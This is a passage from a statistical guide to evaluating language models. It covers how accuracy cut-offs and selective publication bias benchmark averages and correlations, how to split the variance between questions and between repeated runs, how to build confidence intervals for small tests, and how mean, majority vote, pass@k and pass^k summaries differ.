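Sha and Zhao found a reversal of this kind in real benchmark data, although no cut-off produced it. Across all 4,576 models, the rank correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, was about +0.5. In a subset of 188 models it was −0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54. The subset consisted of every model with public scores for the separate parts of each benchmark, and well-known models were overrepresented in it. Six of the fifteen pairs of benchmarks had clearly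 negative correlations in the subset, while all fifteen had positive correlations in the full population.

The researchers attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, but much of it remained after they adjusted for size. The correlation was still +0.32 among the 3,502 models in the full population whose size they could determine, and −0.63 in the subset. They suggest that selection effects or differences in training also contributed. The result shows that the choice of models can reverse a conclusion, but not how much a cut-off of six out of ten would change one, because the subset was chosen by whether detailed scores were available rather than by accuracy.

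The sign of the correlation between two skills matters for any table that combines them in one score. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have correlation r, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. When r is −0.64, the limit is 0.42, so a combined ranking would be a poor guide to at least one of the skills. When r is +0.5, the limit is 0.87.

Other relationships were much more stable. BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.96 in the full population. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subpopulations defined by size, model family and similar criteria. Evaluators can check stability by repeating the analysis on parts of their data. Desai and colleagues divided their 53 models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. Eight of their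 nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth kept its direction but became too uncertain to confirm. Their findings therefore did not come from including weak older models.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses a finer check, removing one model family at a time. It paired seven native-language benchmarks with substitute tests and measured how well the substitutes predicted the native scores of 29 models. It then repeated the analysis without each of 17 model families in turn. The relationships for a Danish and an Estonian benchmark were positive in the full sample but depended on which families were included. An evaluator with eight models can do this by hand, leaving out one model at a time.

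### Trends over time

Older models tend to be weaker, so a fixed cut-off excludes more of them. Suppose developers release four models in one year with success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a year later release successors that are each 20 points better. The average rises from 50% to 70%. If the evaluator includes only models that score at least 60%, the average rises from 70% to 80%, an improvement of 10 points instead of 20. The evaluator can also report progress as the share of models that pass the cut-off, which rises from two in four to three in four.

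A cut-off is less likely to distort the trend in the best model, which rises from 80% to 100% in this example with or without the cut-off. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their common scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that set a new record when they came out. They describe this as similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A trend of this kind does not measure progress in cheap or small models, but a cut-off does not distort it if each year's record holder passes. If the first year's best model in the example had scored 50%, the cut-off would have excluded it and the series would start a year late.

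### Exclusion by evaluators and by developers

Developers can also leave models out by testing several versions and publishing only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4, and argued that such testing inflates ratings, which is an example of the winner's curse.

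To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The general size of the advantage is less certain, because the paper gives simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

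LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and had nothing to do with actual Arena scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new users vote on the released model. It also noted that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing the higher of two scores. Fresh votes are a better answer, for the same reason that new questions protect the main evaluation from luck in the pre-test. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

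Even if every score were perfectly accurate, withholding some would leave readers unable to tell whether the published version was the only one or the best of 27, so they could not judge how reliably the developer produces good models. Willison criticized the operators' first reply on these grounds, saying that withholding the scores hides a valuable signal about how well companies are doing. The published version would still deserve its rating, and LMArena reasonably says that helping developers find their best model is useful.

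A cut-off in a small evaluation is easier to defend if the evaluator fixes it before seeing any scores, applies it to every developer, and reports the rule and the excluded models so that readers can allow for them. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were models whose developers had released at least the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers suggested a public rule for retiring models, such as removing the lowest-scoring 30% within each type of licence. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, promised to mark retired models explicitly.

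### When a cut-off is justified

Evaluators have several good reasons to exclude models, but few of them support a cut-off as high as six out of ten.

Scores near zero are little help in comparing models. Ho and colleagues give the example of the original GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 is much more capable. An evaluator who wants to rank models can leave out those that solve almost nothing and say that the test is too hard to separate them. The zeros still belong in an average, and they are evidence about how hard the questions are.

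This argument does not apply to a model that gets half of the questions right. On the S-shaped curve, a small difference in ability changes the expected score most at 50% and least near 0% and 100%. In the standard version of this curve for right-or-wrong questions, one answer gives information about ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for a model that gets 50% right, 0.09 for one that gets 90% right and about 0.05 for one that gets 5% right. The cut-off of six therefore removes a 50% model, whose answers are nearly three times as informative as those of a 90% model that stays in. Someone worried about uninformative scores would set the cut-off at one or two correct answers and would worry as much about models that get everything right.

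Format failures, which can be mistaken for inability, are a better reason to exclude a model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health recommendations, tested each model on 24 cases and checked only whether it returned readable ratings and covered the list of options. All 19 models in the published results passed, including the old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Format checks can, however, favour more capable models. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model almost never produced a valid score when asked to grade summaries, while larger models of the same family did much better. A format check there would exclude the smallest model and raise the group's average, much as an accuracy cut-off would. The evaluator could say that the excluded model did not follow the format, but not that it was unable to judge summaries.

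Researchers can often fix the answer format instead of leaving out a weaker model. Desai and colleagues tested a small model on a task that required the answer "True" or "False". When the prompt contained no examples, nearly all the model's replies were unreadable, but almost none were once the prompt included an instruction to give only one of those words. In the main study, they retried unreadable answers where a valid one seemed likely to follow, and dropped a model's result on a benchmark only if more than 75% of its answers remained unreadable.

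Refusals need separate treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge, and the researchers counted each refusal as wrong. It would have scored only 33% even if it had answered the rest correctly. An accuracy cut-off on a pre-test of such questions would probably exclude a strong model.

Cost justifies excluding weaker models only when the main evaluation is expensive, as it was in *CLExEval*. Short questions with automatic marking can cost little. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers 205 models, and the complete evaluation of the proprietary ones cost about $200. It deliberately includes a wide range of models to test whether its measure reflects general capability. Asking twenty decimal questions three times each is also cheap for most models.

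If money is short, the evaluator can test a random sample of the models that fail the pre-test. In the example with nine models, five fail. Testing two of these at random and counting each of their results 2.5 times gives an estimate of the average for all nine. The estimate would be imprecise, but unlike the 75% from the four passing models, it would not be biased upwards. Without such a sample, the evaluator can make claims only about the tested models.

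Some questions concern only strong models. A company that will not use a model with an accuracy below 60% loses nothing if the evaluator leaves such models out, provided that the pre-test is accurate. The same is true of someone who wants to know which model is best. Zhu's study is a good example of matching claims to the sample. It says that its main conclusions extend to the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks "and to no wider population". Zhu selected models by how many benchmarks they had results for, and fixed this rule before looking at any score. The rule reduced 548 configurations to 421, including those 96.

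Readers need a list of the excluded models, whatever the reason for leaving them out. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, the researchers published a list of every candidate model, with the reason for each exclusion, and did not quietly replace any that failed. They also kept one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the descriptive results but out of the statistical tests, because its provider had cut off answers, which left its rank uncertain. Evaluators can treat weak models the same way, reporting their scores without including them in every analysis.

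### Comparing studies with different cut-offs

Suppose one study of the nine models uses a cut-off of 60% and another a cut-off of 80%. The first reports an average of 75% and the second 85%, though both measured every model perfectly. Correlations differ too, because a stricter cut-off lowers them more. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, a paper on hiring tests, describes how range restriction creates such artificial differences between studies.

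The simplest way to make the averages comparable is to apply the stricter cut-off to both studies. Both then include only the models that scored 80% and 90%, so both average 85%. This requires individual models' scores and a common pre-test, since six correct answers on a hard pre-test take more ability than six on an easy one. If the pre-tests differ, a reader can compare only the models that appear in both studies. The main questions and scoring rules must also match.

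Correlations can be corrected to a common population only if its spread of ability is known. None of the hiring studies in the meta-analysis recorded the spread among all applicants, so the psychologist Hunter had to estimate it. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that it is also hard to decide whom the population should include, because even the people who apply for a job have partly selected themselves. Similarly, someone decided which models to give the pre-test. If one study started with 30 models of all sizes and the other with ten from leading companies, correcting each result to its own starting group would still leave two different populations.

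## How much certainty a few repeated runs add

In the main evaluation of the running example, every model answers the same twenty questions three times. The second and third runs add forty answers per model, but they reduce the uncertainty much less than forty new questions would.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of answering each question correctly, and p can differ between questions. The average of p over all questions of that kind is the model's generalized accuracy. The variance of p is the between-question variance, b. It is zero if every question is equally hard for the model, and large if the model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong.

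A single answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging this variance over all questions gives the within-question variance, w. If the model answers a question R times and the runs are independent, its average score on that question has variance p(1 − p)/R.

The choice of question and the luck of the runs are separate sources of variation, so their variances add. The model's average on one randomly chosen question has variance b + w/R. Averaging over N independently chosen questions divides this by N:

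variance of the score = (b + w/R) / N.

The standard error of the average score is the square root of its variance, which has one part from differences between questions and another from differences between runs on the same question. Adding questions reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only the second. Miller applied this split to language models in 2024, but it comes from the law of total variance, which is much older.

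Model B, also in the running example, has a generalized accuracy of 70%, with b = 0.15 and w = 0.06. For right-or-wrong answers, b and w always add up to the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With one run on each of the 20 questions, the variance of the score is 0.21/20 = 0.0105, and the standard error is 10.2 percentage points. Three runs per question reduce the within-question part from 0.06 to 0.02 and the standard error to 9.2 points. Unlimited runs would remove the within-question part and leave a standard error of 8.7 points.

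| Runs per question | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 points | 5.5 points | 10.2 points |
| 3 | 9.2 points | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 8.8 points | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 8.7 points | 0 | 0 |

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the variance has no b term and equals w/(NR). Three runs are quite useful here because they reduce the standard error from 5.5 points to 3.2.

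The last column treats the sixty answers as independent results, which gives a standard error of 5.9 points. That is too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. Forty more answers to the same questions lower the standard error for generalized accuracy from 10.2 points to 9.2. Forty answers to new questions would lower it to 5.9, because the model would then have answered sixty different questions once each.

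An evaluator can estimate both variances from the results of two or more runs. If p is the share of runs in which a question was answered correctly, the estimate of w is the average of p(1 − p) × R/(R − 1) over all questions. The estimate of b is the variance of p across questions minus w/R. Model A from earlier had four questions with mixed results, which gives w = 0.067. The variance of p was 0.193, so b = 0.193 − 0.022 = 0.17.

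### Pooled and clustered intervals

Pooling means treating all the answers as one large sample, as in the last column of the table. For generalized accuracy, a pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (R − 1)ρ), where ρ = b/(b + w).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance between questions. For Model B, ρ is 0.71, so the factor is 1.56 with three runs and 2.7 with ten. The pooled interval therefore becomes more misleading as the number of runs increases.

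A clustered interval avoids this by treating the question as the unit. The simplest version, used earlier for Model A, starts from the twenty per-question averages. Another version uses the bootstrap, which simulates new samples from the existing data. A program draws twenty questions at random from the twenty, with repeats allowed, and then draws three runs for each in the same way. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

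Some researchers estimate uncertainty only from the variation between complete runs. Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025), in *EasyMath*, ran three small models ten times each on a test of everyday mathematics. They calculated a 95% interval of 90.62% to 91.05% from the ten scores of the largest model, Gemma 3 4B, and concluded that such measurements are highly representative of the larger models' true capabilities. The interval shows how precisely they know the model's score on those questions, but it does not account for the choice of questions, so it cannot support a claim about everyday mathematics in general.

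### The LeetCode study

Zhou and colleagues measured both variances on 99 programming problems from the practice website LeetCode. They had 16 models attempt each problem five times under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal. LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected each program, which gave 15,840 results. The temperature was 0.3 for nearly all the models. The medians below are for the detailed prompt and exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control.

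GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems, with a pooled interval 8.6 points wide. The correct interval was 18.2 points wide for accuracy on new problems and 4.1 points wide for accuracy on these 99 problems. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for these 99. In simulated data modelled on three of the systems, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the true generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time, while intervals from the two-level bootstrap contained it about 95% of the time.

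The researchers also calculated the most that repeated runs could narrow the interval around a score. Unlimited runs would reduce the score's variance from b + w to b, dividing it by 1 + w/b. The median of this factor across the models was 1.34. Interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so at the median the interval could shrink by at most 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The limit was 2% for Qwen-Turbo and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. It is about 15% for Model B in the running example.

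Repeating the runs added so little certainty because most results were the same every time. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

The study could not separate 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs. One of these was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, for which the probability that the larger model was ahead was only 0.57. The order of the top three was also unresolved. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score but finished first in only 57% of the bootstrap samples. The count of 12 depends slightly on chance in the bootstrap, and it rose to 13 in five of 50 repetitions.

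#### The best number of runs

If answers were the only expense, one run each on as many questions as possible would always be best. But someone has to write and check every new question. Let a question cost c_q and an answer c_a. A budget then pays for N questions with R runs each, at a total cost of N(c_q + R × c_a). For a fixed budget, the variance of the score is proportional to

(b + w/R) × (c_q + R × c_a).

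When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on R: b × c_a × R, which grows with R, and w × c_q / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is

R* = √((w × c_q) / (b × c_a)).

With typical values from the LeetCode study, repeating runs is worthwhile when creating a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating one answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. For Model B, three runs are best when a question costs 22.5 times as much as an answer. If five similar models share the questions, each extra run requires five answers instead of one, so a question would have to cost about 110 times as much as an answer for three runs to be best. That is plausible for a question that an expert spends an hour on, but less so for a decimal calculation that a program can generate.

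The exact number of runs has little effect on the interval's width. If three runs are best for Model B, then under the same budget five runs make the interval only about 1% wider, and a single run makes it about 7% wider.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat questions on their benchmark is to measure how much of the variance lies within questions, rather than to gain precision. A single run cannot measure this, and without knowing it nobody can calculate an interval for benchmark accuracy. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs, although its estimates were rough in their own checks. The median ceiling was only 0.34 above 1, yet estimates from pilots on half of the problems differed from the ceiling on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. The errors would be larger with twenty questions.

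The 14% comes from one benchmark at one temperature, and the researchers warn against applying it to others. Some of the variation between runs may come from the judge, since a program near the time limit can pass once and fail the next time. The formulas can be used with any benchmark with repeated runs.

### Why repetition matters more on some tests

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger swings between runs. The researchers ran nine models on competition mathematics with 20 different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Two of the tests were very small, with 30 questions from AIME 2024 and 40 from AMC 2023. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Several training methods had reportedly improved a small reasoning model, but the gains were within the range of scores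 the original model reached with different seeds. The researchers recommend at least ten runs.

The upper part of that range cannot be correct if the runs of different questions are independent. The within-question variance is at most 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so the standard deviation on 30 questions is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The caption of their plot gives variation of "up to 15%", which may be the gap between the best and worst of the 20 runs. A 15-point gap would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports a similar figure, under 5 points over eight runs on AIME problems, and smaller ones of under 2 points on GPQA and under 0.5 on its other benchmarks.

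The small number of questions explains part of this. The median LeetCode model had w = 0.05, which produces a standard deviation of 2.3 points on 99 problems but 4.1 points on 30, so a standard deviation of 4 points on AIME would not be unusual. A standard deviation of 7 points is also possible on 30 questions, but it would mean w = 0.147. For a model that averages 30%, b would then be only 0.063, and unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 45% instead of 14%.

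The ratio of w to b depends largely on how many questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A question with a 50% chance of success contributes 0.25 to w, one with a 95% chance contributes less than 0.05, and one that the model always fails contributes nothing. Repeated runs therefore reduce the variance little on a test made up of very easy and impossible questions. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in an example from Miller, b is 1/12 and w is 1/6. Two runs then reduce the variance by a third, six runs reduce it by five ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

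The two tasks NIST compared, both from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, show this kind of contrast. Models averaged about 83% on each, but the word problems about tables had more variance between questions, and the logic questions had more variance between runs.

NIST's summary gives no variances for the two tasks, but invented values can show what the pattern implies. An accuracy of 83% means that b + w is 0.141, so a single run of twenty questions has a standard error of 8.4 points on either task. Running the questions three times reduces this to 8.0 points if b = 0.12 and w = 0.021, but to 6.6 points if b = 0.06 and w = 0.081. The average score would not show which task was worth repeating.

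Temperature also changes the ratio, because a low temperature moves the chance of success on most questions towards 0 or 1. In Miller's example with evenly spread chances, temperature zero reduces w from 1/6 to 0 and raises b from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. The scores vary less from run to run, but the uncertainty about new questions is as large as it was with one run at the original temperature, and repeating the runs can no longer reduce it.

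Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. For differences between pairs of models, variation between runs was larger than variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This is better evidence for the role of temperature than comparing the LeetCode and AIME results, because the questions were the same at both settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, and Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3.

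The recommendations also differ because the researchers want to know different things. Hochlehnert and colleagues want scores on a fixed benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce, so every additional run helps. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which used 30 runs per configuration, the best model beat its nearest competitor in only 88% of head-to-head runs. About one time in eight, a laboratory that ran each model once on the same questions would not find the best model ahead. But for Model B's generalized accuracy, increasing the number of runs from three to ten lowers the standard error only from 9.2 points to 8.8.

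### Comparing two models on the same questions

Model A scored 65% in its three runs. Suppose Model B gets 42 of its 60 answers right, or 70%. Each score has a standard error of more than 9 points. If the two models had answered different questions, the variances would add, and the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 13.5 points.

Both models answered the same twenty questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. They had the same number of correct runs on fifteen questions. Model B always succeeded on two questions that Model A always failed, and Model A always succeeded on one that Model B always failed. On the remaining two questions they differed by a single run, with each model ahead once. The standard deviation of the twenty differences is 0.41, and dividing it by √20 gives a standard error of 9.1 points.

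This paired comparison, which Miller recommends for language models, is more precise because an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects both models alike. The gain is larger when the same questions are hard for both models. In the example, the correlation between their per-question averages is 0.55, but the 95% interval for the difference still runs from about −13 to 23 points, so the data do not show which model is better. The models' averages differ on only five questions, and Model A scores higher on two of them.

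Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Both models tend to fail on the same questions, so subtracting their scores removes much of the between-question variance, but their run-to-run variance is independent and adds up. For the difference between Models A and B, b is about 0.12 and w about 0.13. One run would give a standard error of 11.3 points, three runs give 9.1, and unlimited runs would give 7.8. Repetition can narrow the interval by up to 31%, twice as much as for Model B alone.

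Wang found the same pattern in real results, using millions of answers from many models and benchmarks. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, variation between runs usually added more uncertainty to a paired comparison than variation between questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from variation between runs was about twice the standard error from variation between questions. On a software-engineering benchmark, it was about six times as large in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model.

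For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated how far apart two models with about 50% accuracy must be for the difference to be statistically significant. With one run and an unpaired comparison, the gap must be 12 points. Either pairing the comparison or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

These results do not contradict the LeetCode study, whose 14% limit applies to the score of one model. However, the 12 unresolved pairs in that study came from paired comparisons, so even pairing with five runs did not separate most neighbours on 99 problems. Wang's data come only from tests with right-or-wrong answers, and averaging may not suit every purpose. For example, a user who takes a majority vote over several answers cares more about the result of the vote than about the average run.

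Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), this minimum is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For Models A and B, it is 32 points with one run per question, 26 with three and 22 with unlimited runs. To detect a true difference of 5 points, the evaluator would need about 520 questions with three runs each, or about 800 with one run each. The three-run plan would require nearly twice as many answers in total.

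Tests on real benchmarks confirm that very short evaluations cannot reliably rank similar models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, took small subsets of large benchmarks and checked how often they ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They called a subset reliable for a pair if it did so at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing the questions was reliable for models 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51% of comparisons among instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters were unreliable. Ranking models with similar scores often required as many as 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialized selection methods.

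### Intervals for very small tests

The rule of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. But twenty right-or-wrong answers can produce only 21 different scores, and the distribution of those scores is lopsided when accuracy is near 100%. The evaluator also has to estimate the standard error from the same few answers, and the estimate is too small when the model gets nearly everything right by luck.

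A model with a true accuracy of 95% that answers twenty questions once each gets all twenty right 36% of the time. The nominal 95% interval then contains only 100%, so it misses the true accuracy. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Overall, it contains the true accuracy about 64% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues compared several kinds of interval on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. The ordinary bootstrap was also too narrow on small tests, so it does not solve the problem. For single runs with right-or-wrong answers, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both worked well. The Wilson interval contains every candidate accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that the candidate accuracy itself implies. It therefore does not collapse at 100%. For an observed share x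 of correct answers among n questions, its limits are

[x + z²/(2n) ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 14 correct answers out of 20, x is 0.70 and z²/n is 0.192. The middle of the interval is (0.70 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.668, and the half-width is 0.223/1.192 = 0.187, so the interval runs from 48% to 85%, compared with 50% to 90% under the ordinary rule. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 76% to 99%.

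With three runs per question, entering 60 for n would be wrong because it would pool the answers again. Survey statisticians use an effective sample size instead. Model B's score has a variance of 0.0085 with three runs, and a single answer has a variance of 0.21, so the sixty answers give as much certainty as single answers to 0.21/0.0085, or about 25, different questions. With n = 25 and a score of 70%, the Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 84%. If a model gets all sixty answers right, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size can't be calculated. The cautious choice is then to enter 20, the number of questions, which gives the same interval as a single perfect run, 84% to 100%.

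Bowyer and colleagues offer a more complete solution for grouped results. They assume that each group has its own success rate and that these rates are spread around the overall accuracy by an unknown amount. They then find which overall accuracies fit the data. In their simulations, this was the only method that gave correct intervals at every sample size, including in tests where the usual clustered standard errors failed. They designed it for several questions about one passage of text, but three runs of one question form a group in the same way.

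The Wilson interval and this model both require answers that are either right or wrong, so neither applies to partial credit. For partial-credit scores on twenty questions, an evaluator can at least replace 1.96 with 2.09, the value from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the standard error being estimated from the data. This change does not correct for a lopsided distribution of scores.

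### Questions that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the twenty questions are independent. They are not independent if an evaluator writes five calculation problems and makes four versions of each by changing the numbers. A model that can solve one version can probably solve the others, so the versions behave somewhat like repeated runs of a single question.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how scores vary when problems share templates, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. A small model's scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. The usual confidence intervals, which ignore templates, stayed about equally wide, so the share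 that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The factor for pooled runs also applies here, with the number of versions per template replacing the number of runs. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from templates based on 15 other questions. With ten versions per template, the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. Multiplying the usual standard error of 3.4 points by this factor gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. If Model B's twenty questions were four versions each of five calculations, the same ρ would raise its standard error from 9.2 points to 16.5, and the twenty questions would give about as much certainty as six independent ones.

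The effect is much smaller when the questions have less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, differences between the software projects that the tasks came from accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical model's results.

Treating each template as a cluster works poorly when there are few templates. With ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. With tasks from a single software project, the intervals never contained it, because one project provides no information about how much projects differ. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other questions and widens the interval accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator who has no earlier results can avoid much of the problem by writing twenty different calculations instead of several versions of a few.

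## What different summaries of repeated runs measure

The last section used the mean of each question's three runs. Other ways of combining the three results into one score can produce very different numbers. A majority vote counts a question as solved if at least two of the three runs are right. Success on any run, which researchers call pass@k for k runs, requires at least one right answer. Success on every run, written pass^k, requires all k answers to be right.

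Suppose a model solves a question 60% of the time and is run three times independently. All three runs succeed with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. All three fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.936. Exactly two succeed with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority vote is correct with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648.

| Summary of three runs | Expected score on a question solved 60% of the time | Model A on its twenty questions |
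|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 65% |
| Majority vote | 0.65 | 65% |
| Success on any run (pass@3) | 0.94 | 75% |
| Success on every run (pass^3) | 0.22 | 55% |

Model A got eleven questions right three times, two twice, two once and five never, which gives the last column.

The mean suits someone who will ask once and use the answer, and the majority vote suits someone who will ask three times and take the most common answer. Success on any run is relevant only if the user can recognise a right answer, as a programmer with automatic tests can. People who ask for a decimal calculation usually can't tell whether the answer is right, although they can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back. Success on every run suits a job that a program repeats many times, where each failure causes serious problems.

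Voting raises the chance of success on questions that the model solves more than half the time and lowers it on the others. For example, a 40% chance of success on a single run falls to 35% with a vote over three runs. A vote on decimal answers also needs a rule for whether 3.7 and 3.72 count as the same answer, and another for what to do when all three runs give different answers.

A majority answer does not show how close the vote was. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of made-up words, had models choose between two options in three runs and kept the majority answer. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% of items in one experiment and 36% in the other, compared with the 25% expected if it had chosen at random with equal odds.

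### Why scores with different summaries cannot be compared

A model that solves every question 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. This equals Model A's mean, although Model A is far better. As the number of runs, k, grows, success on at least one run becomes more likely and success on every run becomes less likely, so either score is hard to interpret without knowing k.

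Readers can't convert one summary into another without knowing how success is spread over the questions. For example, a model with a 60% chance of solving each question has a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%. A model that always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest has the same mean, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%.

Real models differ in this way too. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests how well AI agents trace changes in land use from satellite images, reports how many of 226 questions each model got right in three, two, one or none of its three runs. Readers can calculate all four summaries from these counts.

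| Model | Mean | Majority vote | Any run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 84.1% | 89.8% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 39.8% | 62.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 19.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash have nearly equal means, differing by only two right answers out of 678. DeepSeek Flash scores 5 points higher on success in at least one run but 9 points lower on success in every run. GPT-6 Luna clearly beats Qwen 3.7 Flash on the first three summaries but trails it by two questions on the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

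If two studies used different numbers of runs, an evaluator with the full results can still put both on the same k. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, give the usual estimates for a question with c right answers in n runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C counts combinations, as in the pre-test formula, so pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one right answer, and pass^k is the share that contain only right answers. For Model A, pass@2 is 72% and pass^2 is 58%. These are the figures to compare with those of a model that someone ran only twice.

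### Averaging answers instead of scores

When answers are numerical, an evaluator can also average them before marking. Suppose the correct answer is 3.0 and a model answers 2.0, 3.1 and 3.9. The average answer is 3.0, which earns full credit. If the evaluator instead marks each answer by exact matching and then averages the scores, the result is zero.

Conversely, the average answer can be wrong even when most runs are right. If the correct answer is 3.0 and the runs give 3.0, 3.0 and 9.0, the average score is 0.67, but the average answer is 5.0. Under exact matching, even trivial differences between answers matter. The average of 3.72, 3.72 and 3.73 is 3.7233, which fails unless the evaluator rounds it.

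Averaging answers reduces errors that vary from run to run but keeps errors that recur. If a model's answers are too high by B on average and vary around that level with variance v, the expected squared error is B² + v for one answer and B² + v/R for the average of R independent answers. The average answer is never farther from the truth than the single answers are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction do not grow. Under a right-or-wrong rule, however, the average answer can score worse than the single answers do on average, as the example with 9.0 shows.

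Averaging the answers makes sense when the user will also average them, for instance to estimate a parcel's weight from several guesses. The evaluation then measures the procedure of asking three times and averaging, so any model compared with it must be tested the same way. For calculations with one right answer, the evaluator in the running example should mark each answer and average the scores. A user who wants a single number from three calculations is usually better off with the median (the middle value), which is right whenever at least two of the three answers are right.

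Marking only the averaged answer also leaves one score per question, so the evaluator cannot tell how much the results vary between runs.

### Best runs and missing runs

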